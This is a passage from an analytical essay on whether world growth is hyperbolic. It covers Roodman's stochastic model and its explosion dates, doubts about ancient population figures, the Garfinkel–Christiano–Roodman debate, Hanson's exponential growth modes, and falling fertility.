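Roodman objects to how Kremer's method treats chance events. Suppose growth is hyperbolic with B = 1 and begins at 0.05% a year, so that the population quadruples in 1,500 years. If a run of good harvests had made the starting population 10% larger, it would also have grown 10% faster at first, and after 1,500 years it would be 57% above the original path. If a plague had made the starting population 10% smaller, it would end up 31% below that path. Hyperbolic growth magnifies early shocks, and it magnifies good luck more than bad luck, so the range of possible outcomes has a long upper tail.

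Ordinary least squares does not account for this. It calculates growth from the level at the start of each period and adds a random error at the end, as if nothing that happened during the period affected what came next. The method is also inconsistent, because applying the equation over two successive five-year periods produces a different distribution of errors from the one it assumes for a single ten-year period. This matters because Kremer's data contain periods of very different lengths.

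Roodman uses a stochastic differential equation instead, which adds randomness at every instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is output, the first term in the brackets represents hyperbolic growth, and δ is depreciation, which is negative in all his fits. The last term contains dW, an infinitesimal step of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y, and the next instant's growth starts from the new level, so the effects of the shocks build up.

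Roodman chose this form of randomness because it makes the problem solvable. If X = Y^(−B), then X follows a process that economists already use to model interest rates, and mathematicians know its exact probability distribution. Infinite output corresponds to X = 0, an ordinary value that a random path can reach. Given output at one date, he can therefore calculate how likely any level was at the next date, whether the gap is nine years or five thousand. He then finds the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole record most likely. The disadvantage is that B now determines how both growth and the size of the shocks depend on the level of output, and there is no economic reason to link the two.

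To compare the methods, Roodman simulated many histories in which B was 0.552 and sampled them at the same relative intervals as the real record. His method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for least squares. As he acknowledges, his method was bound to be more precise, because he generated the histories with the equation it assumes. The test shows how much precision his method adds if that equation is right.

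### Estimates of the explosion date

Roodman's paper is dated June 2020 but appeared on arXiv only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. He calculates gross world product by multiplying population by income per person. He sets income at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE, a standard estimate of subsistence, and uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for later dates where they exist. In the gaps before 1500, he assumes that income moved in step with population. Most of the early output series is therefore a population series with small adjustments, so the doubts about ancient population apply to it too.

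His preferred fit begins in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. It gives the figures cited earlier, B = 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for the explosion to infinite output. B has a standard error of 0.05, and the fit easily rejects exponential growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the same work, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of the 2047 date. That range reflects uncertainty about the model's constants. Neither the range nor the fitted probability that output will never explode, about one in 10^69, accounts for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

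Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE partly because earlier figures are speculative and partly because language, which appeared perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, may have changed how ideas spread. He prefers data at ten-year intervals because annual figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which could make the long-run effect of size look weaker than it is. The table shows how the results change when he alters either choice. The last column gives the result of putting the 2019 level of output into each fitted equation.

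| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year | Growth rate implied for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 5% |
| 1 million BCE | Decennial | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 8% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 4% |
| 10,000 BCE | Decennial | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 7% |

World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, but the preferred equation implies that it should already have been growing almost twice as fast. This is why the simple calculation from actual growth, with the same B, gave a date around 2060.

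The choice of starting date has an even larger effect on the model's account of the past. When fitted to data from one million BCE onward, the model gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off, and they took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. When fitted from 10,000 BCE, it makes a takeoff almost certain. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, since only a species that took off could study its own takeoff. His other explanation is that the model leaves out something substantial, which he has no doubt is true.

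Large errors in the ancient data change the results less than one might expect. Roodman reran the preferred fit after cutting output in 10,000 BCE to about 37% of his estimate, with smaller cuts for later dates. B fell to 0.49 and the median year moved to 2050. Raising the early figures by equivalent factors gave a B of 0.62 and a median year of 2043. But both tests shift all the early figures in the same direction, by amounts that change smoothly over time. An error confined to one millennium could alter the shape of the curve much more.

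Roodman also fitted the model to a series by the economist Brad De Long that ends in 2000. De Long estimated early incomes differently and added a fourfold increase in output since 1800 to allow for new and better products. The model fitted to this series gives a median explosion year of 2022, which passed with nothing resembling an explosion. Fitted to Roodman's own series cut off at 2000, it gives 2031.

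Passing the median explosion date without an explosion is only mild evidence against a model, since half of the simulated paths explode later. The growth rate is a better test. With B = 0.55, an economy due to explode in 2047 should be growing at nearly 9% a year by late 2026. The world economy has grown about 3% a year so far in the 2020s. It could still catch up with Roodman's curve, but only if growth accelerates again.

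### Where the fitted models fail

Roodman also checks how well the model would have predicted each observation from earlier ones. For 1820, he fits it to the data up to 1700 and simulates thousands of paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these paths. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had been fitted to some of the faster growth by then. Observations since 1960 have been low relative to the predictions. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in recent decades. If the model were right, high and low observations would come in no particular order, but a formal test of the preferred fit rejects this (p = 0.007).

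These failures are easy to miss in his graph of the whole record, where actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. This test is less demanding than it sounds because he chose the model's constants to fit this record and the simulated histories vary enormously. In one set of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

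The model does worse with income per person, where a typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. For population, it gives B = 0.56, almost the same as for output, but a later median explosion date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The fall in fertility slowed population growth much more than output growth, so a curve that fits recent population figures takes far longer to diverge.

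This estimate of B is about half of Kremer's 1.03. The table compares recorded growth after each date with the growth the two equations give for Kremer's population figures, using his slope of 0.524 and Roodman's population fit.

| Year | Population (millions) | Recorded growth (% a year) | Kremer's slope | Roodman's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
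| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 | 0.72 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 | 0.90 |

Kremer's line is very accurate for 1700 and 1900 but far too low before Christ. Roodman's curve does better in the ancient periods but gives little more than a third of the actual growth after 1960. Kremer's exponent, near 1, describes the acceleration of recent centuries, while Roodman's 0.55 is closer to an average over twelve thousand years that include the slowdown. The exponent seems to have changed over time, so neither estimate is likely to hold for all of human history.

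### How an explosion can become a collapse

A hyperbolic equation doesn't have to end in infinity if growth destroys something that production needs. Roodman illustrates this with the simulated economy of population, technology, capital and skills that exploded around 1800. Its production also needs natural resources, and he held their supply fixed in that run.

He then lets resources regenerate at 0.1% a year while production uses them up in proportion to output. For a long time output is so small that resources build up, which helps growth and brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Once output begins to explode, it uses up resources much faster than they regenerate, and both output and resources soon fall to zero.

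Output in this economy is proportional to the stock of resources raised to the power 0.1, so halving the stock lowers output by only 7%, and losing 99.9% of it only halves output. But the inputs multiply one another, so output is zero when any input is zero, and an exploding economy can use up a finite stock very quickly.

Roodman uses this simulation to argue that we can't dismiss accelerating growth models just because the simplest ones predict infinite output. A small addition to the model removes the infinity and keeps the acceleration. It also changes what the fitted dates mean, since the same history of accelerating growth can precede either an enormous boom or a crash. He doesn't offer the simulation as a forecast, and he considers it an important omission that nobody in it responds to scarcity by conserving resources or looking for substitutes.

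### Regions separated by the sea

Kremer used the end of the last ice age as a rough natural experiment, since we cannot tell from a single world history what would have happened with fewer people. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined some parts of the world, almost ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania.

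If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most people and so the most potential inventors. By 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect them, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology. Kremer argues that they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

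If technology were unrelated to land area, the four inhabited regions would come out in this order by chance one time in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers the probability to one in 120.

Kremer then tried to predict population density as well as rank. With B = 1, density after t years is

density = 1 / (1/d₀ − c × t × area)

where d₀ is the initial density, which he sets at 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere, and c is the extra growth per person. He chose c to match the Old World in 1500 and calculated the other densities from it.

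| Region | Area (million km²) | Population in about 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that size makes little difference to population density among small regions and a large difference among large ones. Australia has more than 100 times the area of Tasmania but a similar density, while the Old World has 11 times the area of Australia and more than 150 times the density. But the model's prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Kremer can raise it to about 0.2 people per square kilometer by assuming a larger initial population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, but that is still too low.

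The calibration also requires growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope in Kremer's regressions. As with the ancient data, the regression slope is too small to produce the Old World of 1500. Kremer notes the discrepancy and attributes part of it to treating the world as one unit in the regressions but as separate regions in the calibration.

Tasmania is the most informative case because its people began as part of the Australian population, with much the same tools. They fell behind and also lost some technology. Archaeologists have found bone tools that earlier Tasmanians made and later ones did not, though the Tasmanians probably also invented a simple boat during their isolation. Kremer's simple equation cannot produce such a loss, because in it even a tiny population adds to technology and none is ever lost. He suggests adding a rate at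 which knowledge decays, so that a small enough society could decline or die out.

The odds of one in 24 and one in 120 overstate the evidence for the loop. They apply to the hypothesis that land area and technology are unrelated, but a large region has advantages besides more inventors. It probably has more kinds of plants and animals, for example. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond (1997) counts 14 species of large mammal domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 of them from Eurasia. A continent with horses, cattle, wheat and barley might have led the others even if population had no effect on invention.

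The starting conditions were not equal either. People had lived in Africa far longer than in the Americas, and much of Australia is desert. Kremer also had to rank technology by judgement, knowing which order the theory predicted. With only four or five regions, nobody can separate the effects of population, climate, domesticable species and the date of first settlement. The comparison makes it hard to believe that technology advanced at the same pace everywhere, but it cannot provide a reliable estimate of B.

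### Larger samples: population density and toolkits

Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared the territories of many present-day countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since each territory took up farming as an indicator of its technology, and explained differences in that date by the wild plants and animals available for domestication. Territories with an earlier start and better land had denser populations, but people there were not measurably richer. (The income estimates for these dates are few and rough, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.)

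This is good evidence for the Malthusian half of the loop, in which better technology supports more people at the same income, but it does not test whether more people improve technology. If anything, it strengthens the alternative explanation of Kremer's ranking, because it shows that a lucky supply of plants and animals could lead to both advanced technology and a dense population.

Anthropologists have tested the other half by counting tools. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism to explain the Tasmanian losses. People try to copy the most skilled toolmaker they know. Most do worse than the person they copy, but occasionally someone does better. A large population makes enough attempts for the best to match or beat the previous standard, but a small one may not. A difficult skill then gets a little worse each generation until nobody has it.

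Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found support for this in the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between these two extremes, each doubling of population corresponds to about a quarter more kinds of tool. But Hawaii had almost 16 times as many people as the next largest society in the sample, so it strongly influences the result.

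Mark Collard and colleagues found no such effect in a sample of 20 groups in *Causes of Toolkit Variation Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2005). The best predictor was the risk of running out of food. People in harsher environments had more tools, and more complex ones. In 2013, Collard and other colleagues found that population did matter among small-scale farmers and herders, even after accounting for that risk. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reject the hypothesis more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), arguing that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn and are not supported by the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

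Contact between groups may explain some of the disagreement. Hunter-gatherers on a continent can learn from their neighbours, so the size of their own group may be a poor measure of how many people they learn from. Islanders have fewer neighbours, so Oceania is a better place to test the hypothesis. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a researcher who finds no effect can always say that the relevant population was larger than the group in the sample.

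An experiment can avoid this problem by fixing the size of the group. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets and could learn from one another. Larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. Group size was clearly the cause, but a game among a few students is very different from invention over thousands of years.

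The toolkit studies give some support to the idea that larger populations keep more technology, especially when they are isolated. The population-ideas loop also requires larger populations to add technology faster, which a count of tools at one date cannot measure.

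## Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer and Roodman fitted smooth curves to estimates of ancient populations, which nobody measured. If those estimates are wrong by even a modest factor, the gradual acceleration before the Industrial Revolution may not have happened. The growth rate could instead have stayed roughly constant for thousands of years and then jumped once or several times.

### Where the ancient figures come from

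Most countries held their first modern census in the nineteenth century. Toby Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (2023) compares six long-run series, and for earlier periods all six consist mostly of educated guesses.

The most influential guesses are those in McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, Kremer's main source. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both. They assumed that Afghanistan had half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. Their estimate for the world before 10,000 BC rests partly on how densely gorillas live today, as Newberry points out. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to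 one speculative paragraph in an older book.

McEvedy and Jones also defended their figure for the year 1 by saying it fitted an "exponentially rising curve". This is worrying because a low figure for that year makes growth look slower before it and faster after it. Kremer argued that assuming steady growth would hide acceleration. That holds when a compiler fills the gap between two dates with known populations, but here the assumption may have influenced the population figure for one of the dates.

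Population estimates vary widely even for well-documented places. According to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a blog post on ancient history, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some census figures survive. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty.

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, the economist Brad De Long (1998) nevertheless found that the long-run series for world totals were all close together, except for one estimate for about 5000 BC that was eight times the others. He added that this did not make them correct, "just that they are the same".

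These series are the same because compilers copy one another. De Long took Kremer's series. Angus Maddison relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500, though he changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Newberry judges HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use, to be essentially the atlas with better recent figures and some regional revisions. Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) relies on HYDE before 1800. These later series therefore provide little independent check on Kremer's result, because they mostly repeat the atlas's figures.

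HYDE at least includes error ranges, which are about ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Its central estimate for 10,000 BC is 4.4 million people, with a range from fewer than 10,000 to 8.9 million.

Estimates of ancient output add little evidence independent of the population estimates. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to calculate ancient incomes from population growth. An error in population therefore affects his output figures twice, through the number of people and through their estimated income. If he overstated population growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, he overstated income per person by about $117, which is more than a quarter of the $404 he estimates for the year 1 before adjusting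 for new kinds of goods.

### One wrong number

The table keeps Kremer's population figures of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500, and varies his figure for the year 1 by a factor of 1.5 in each direction, which is well within HYDE's error range.

| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to the year 1 | Annual growth, the year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
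| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With Kremer's figure, growth was 1.6 times as fast after the year 1 as before it. With the low figure it was 2.6 times as fast, and with the high figure growth slowed. The acceleration disappears if the figure is about 231 million, only 36% above Kremer's.

The evidence for an acceleration after 1500 is much stronger. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.34% a year between 1500 and 1900, about eight times the average rate from 10,000 BC to 1500. If the true population in 1500 was 50% larger than he estimated, growth after 1500 was still about five times as fast as before.

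### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

If population hadn't grown at all before 1700 and had grown at a steady 2% a year afterwards, a regression on the whole record would still give a positive B. Garfinkel uses this example to argue that only data from before the Industrial Revolution can show whether the revolution continued an older trend.

He therefore fitted the hyperbolic equation repeatedly to population figures starting in 10,000 BC, ending the sample at a later date each time. B was not significantly greater than zero until the sample reached about 1750. For the sample ending in 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was significantly positive for most end dates, but this result depended on a single observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that observation, B was indistinguishable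 from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

These results are evidence against B = 1, but much weaker evidence against smaller values. The top of the interval, 0.5, is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, and we could easily miss a real effect with data this poor. Garfinkel doesn't put much weight on the regressions either, since he thinks many of the data points are close to armchair guesses. He mainly concludes that we don't know how growth behaved before the modern era.

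He prefers to explain this as a phase transition, in which growth was slow until some barrier fell or some new feedback began during the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He bases this mainly on economic history. The key inventions came overwhelmingly from Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, made negligible technical progress in the same period. Pre-industrial societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or fuel, and could use wind and water power only on site, until fossil fuels removed these limits.

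Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen for one account of how the barrier fell. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made it worthwhile to build labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. Growth that had depended on trade could then continue through invention and spread to other countries.

Kremer's equation doesn't predict where an invention will appear, so Britain's small size is only a mild problem for it. The energy argument is better because it identifies a real one-time change, but the timing doesn't fit well. Coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century, and growth had been speeding up since about 1500. Garfinkel accepts this and attributes much of the earlier acceleration to trade and to crops from the Americas.

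### Christiano and Roodman reply

In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data. He agreed that the figures for the year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to make any inference from them worthless. But he thought this only removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and doesn't provide evidence for jumps, so people should fall back on whichever explanation was more plausible to begin with.

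He thinks that is continuous acceleration, partly because it is simpler. A model with three exponential periods has more adjustable constants than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also pointed out that people take the jumps seriously mainly because historians describe the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sudden. He argued that Garfinkel can't rely on that impression while dismissing population figures that rest on similar guesswork.

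The simplicity argument seems weaker to me than it did to Christiano, if only because I see no particular reason to expect one simple equation to describe foragers, farmers and factory workers alike. Garfinkel makes much the same point about the differences between these economies.

Christiano's stronger argument concerns the period after 1500. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.33% in the early eighteenth, 0.45% in the late eighteenth, 0.58% in the early nineteenth and 0.82% in the last quarter of the nineteenth. (It did not grow at all between 1600 and 1650.) A sudden switch from one constant rate to another would not produce this pattern. Garfinkel replied that there is no reason to expect a transition lasting a few centuries to look like two exponentials joined together. That's fair, but a hypothesis that allows the transition to last four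 hundred years and take any shape is very hard to refute.

Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about how much the period before 1500 matters. Christiano expects acceleration to come after a certain number of doublings rather than a certain number of years. In De Long's preferred series, world output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and more than nine times between 1500 and 2000. By that measure, the five centuries after 1500 contain at least as much evidence as the previous 11,500 years. Garfinkel wants to know whether population caused the Industrial Revolution, and the relevant evidence for that question comes from before 1500.

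Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel's post moved between two versions of the hypothesis, B = 1 and B > 0. Only the second matters for whether growth accelerates towards a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 is mainly evidence against Kremer's estimate. Garfinkel agreed and said that mixing the two had made parts of his document confusing.

Roodman also objected to comparing curves without stating how the data should vary around them. Any curve fits any data if an error term can absorb the difference, so a test has to assume something about the errors, usually that they are independent. If a curve levels off in 1950 and population keeps rising, the later errors all have the same sign and the assumption fails. Kremer had checked his errors for such problems, so Roodman thought Garfinkel was wrong to say that the regressions showed only that growth had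 increased.

Roodman acknowledged that his model does badly by this standard around the Industrial Revolution, and said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past. But he lacked a simple theory that would generate the episodes. A curve made of several exponentials describes when growth changed, but it doesn't explain how the state of the economy led to the change.

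Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, suggested that the two pictures may describe the same process at different scales. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a lot and later ones gain less, until every farm has a tractor and the growth from that invention ends. Total output rises smoothly when many such bursts overlap and stagnates when they are far apart. The size of the affected sector also matters. Even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

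### Counting charcoal and bones

Population estimates that don't rely on the atlas would be more useful than further argument about it. Archaeologists can make such estimates by collecting radiocarbon dates from charcoal, bones and other remains. More people leave more remains, so a period with many dated remains probably had a larger population than one with few.

The method has several weaknesses. Old material is more likely to have decayed, which makes early populations look too small. Archaeologists dig more in some places and periods than in others. The curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years has wiggles that can create false peaks. In small samples, a gap between dates may be due to chance. The amount of waste also grows more slowly than population.

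Garfinkel looked at published graphs for several regions. Most showed a short, large increase, which archaeologists often linked to the start of intensive farming, followed by a plateau or decline. Over the few thousand years around each increase, average growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If these graphs are right, growth had already been about that fast in earlier periods.

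Christiano was not persuaded. The supposed turning point came at a different date in each region, and he suspected that researchers had identified the start of "intensive" farming by looking for when population took off. He had also fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks, and single runs looked much like the archaeological graphs. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon series could not help decide between the two views at all. He had originally used genetic data too, but conceded that it was probably no help. Geneticists estimate an "effective" population size that measures genetic diversity, and it can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one group replaces another.

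Garfinkel had not analysed the radiocarbon data statistically. Alex Lintz, who had worked with him on the project, did so in a master's thesis and found that Kremer's relationship between population and growth did not seem to hold. Populations jumped a few times and stagnated for long periods, with no clear overall pattern until the past few hundred years. China's population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after people there took up farming. Lintz warned that he had rushed much of the thesis and that it contained errors, but he thought correcting them would not change the main results.

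Later work also points to uneven growth. In Texas, radiocarbon dates suggest that hunter-gatherer populations grew in waves, separated by periods in which people competed for limited resources. In *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, Roe and Hinz (2024) note that archaeologists have inferred a boom and bust after farming arrived in several parts of the world. It is still unclear whether this pattern was typical of early farming, and they set out to estimate how common it was.

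Long regional stagnation is a problem for the simplest form of Kremer's theory, in which an isolated population should grow faster as it gets larger. It is a smaller problem for a noisy trend in the world total, because if regions take off in different millennia, their sum can rise fairly smoothly even though no single region grows smoothly.

### Hanson's growth modes

The jumps can also be part of a longer pattern. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats world history as a series of growth modes, each with a constant growth rate far above the last. His simplest model adds them together:

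output = c₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Each term is one mode, with its own size c and doubling time d. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and at first has almost no effect on total growth. Because it doubles much faster than the rest, it eventually becomes the largest term, and the total growth rate rises to match its own.

Hanson used De Long's preferred output series, with newer genetic estimates of population before 10,000 BC. The table shows his results from the May 2000 version, which he revised again that October. Each date is when that mode becomes the largest.

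| Mode | Sum of exponentials: doubling time | Date | Flexible version: doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thinks it is there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. His flexible version drops it and combines two modes, x and y, with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

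combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so the switch is more sudden when a is larger. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which gives farming 84% of the weight once its output is twice that of hunting. For the change to industry, a is 0.094, and industry has 52% of the weight when its term is twice the farming term. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while better farming released workers for industry and industry improved farming.

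Both versions fit the data much more closely than a hyperbola. The average error is 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the flexible version, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson's hyperbola also leaves out random shocks, so this comparison doesn't test a model like Roodman's.

The data for the hunting mode are especially thin. Hanson estimates that there were about 10,000 people two million years ago, and De Long's series has 4 million in 10,000 BC. That is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years, which matches the fitted doubling time. The only estimate in between, about half a million people, is close to the same exponential curve, but three points can't show whether growth was steady for two million years. Genetic evidence is consistent with steady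 exponential growth over that period but doesn't establish it.

Newberry finds that HYDE's figures broadly support two shifts, one at the start of farming and one around the Industrial Revolution. He warns that this doesn't mean anything special happened at those times. A hyperbola on an ordinary graph is also nearly flat for a long time before it turns sharply upwards.

### A faster mode

In the flexible version, each new mode doubles between 147 and 239 times as fast as the one before. Hanson gets a third ratio by counting the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. If the next mode speeds up by one of these factors, its doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Within six years of becoming noticeable, such a mode would multiply output by more than all growth since two million BC has.

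The timing is much less certain. If each mode lasts about as many doublings of output as an earlier one did, the flexible version gives dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072 for the next transition. The first two had passed before Hanson published the estimate. A slightly different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson suggests that computers able to replace most human labour might cause the transition.

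The forecast extrapolates from two economic transitions and one biological one, so its precision is illusory. The models' record on ordinary growth is also mixed. Fitted to data up to 1900, the plain sum predicts a 35-fold increase in output in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The flexible version, which Hanson prefers, predicts only a 22-fold increase. Fitted to data up to 2000, the flexible version puts the world halfway between farming and industrial growth in 2020, with output doubling every 12.5 years. World output took 19 years to double before 2019, or perhaps 16 with an allowance for new goods like the one in De Long's series. Either figure is closer to the plain sum's prediction of 15 years.

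Averaged over whole modes, a staircase of this kind is roughly hyperbolic. In the flexible version, output doubled about 8.9 times in the hunting mode, then the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. In the farming mode, output doubled about 7.6 times, then the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. On average, the growth rate therefore rises as output to the power of about 0.9, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.9. If the steps continued, each mode would last a fraction as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into a finite period. Roodman pointed this out in his reply to Garfinkel. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence after a few more decades of such growth.

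A one-off transition has no such implication, because whatever barrier fell around 1800 can't fall again. But Garfinkel leaves open whether the Industrial Revolution was the only jump. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions.

### Evidence that could separate the three shapes

If acceleration was smooth, the growth rate rose during the farming era, whereas in Hanson's staircase it stayed roughly constant from the start of farming until the approach to the Industrial Revolution. A one-off transition is also easiest to defend if the rate was roughly constant over that period. The next table shows what each possibility implies for the year 1, assuming that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 are correct and that there were no shocks in between.

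| Growth between 10,000 BC and 1500 | Population in the year 1 |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 231 million |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 77 million |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 29 million |
| Kremer's figure | 170 million |

Kremer's figure is closest to the constant rate's prediction. But HYDE's error of ±75% would give a range of 43 to 298 million around it, which includes the predictions of both the constant rate and B = 0.55. To distinguish between those two, historians would need to know the population in the year 1 to within a factor of about 1.7. They would also need estimates for several other dates, since one plague or one good century could change a single figure by almost as much. The estimates would have to come from separate evidence, such as excavated houses or tax registers, rather than from a curve drawn between better-known dates. Christiano thought China's population series was the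 only dataset in Garfinkel's document that could be informative on its own.

Evidence from the farming era can't distinguish the staircase from the one-off transition, because both allow a constant growth rate during it. The most useful evidence comes from the years around the start of farming, when the staircase requires a large and lasting rise in the growth rate. Skeletons from cemeteries show that birth rates rose as people took up farming, but not how much death rates rose too, so archaeologists still disagree about whether population growth accelerated. Christiano accepted that smooth acceleration would also be hard to defend if growth before farming was zero rather than just slow.

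Modern data are far better, and smooth acceleration fits them worst. It implies that growth should have kept rising through the twentieth century. Christiano conceded that the slowdown of recent decades falls in the tail of what such a model predicts, whereas both of the other shapes would lead us to expect steady growth after a jump.

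## Why growth stopped accelerating

The growth rate of world output is roughly the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of output per person. Both of these rates have stopped rising, but at different times and for different reasons.

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in the 1960s, then slowed because women had fewer children. Roodman cites United Nations figures of 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. The UN's 2024 revision puts the current figure at 2.3, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. A population with low death rates needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. World population is still rising because the large generations born earlier are now reaching childbearing age, as the demographer Frank Swiaczny explains in Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

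The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) puts world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which implies average growth of less than 0.4% a year. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

Even this projection may be too high. Economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility has already fallen below replacement worldwide and population will peak in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They expect a peak of only 9.0 billion, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper.

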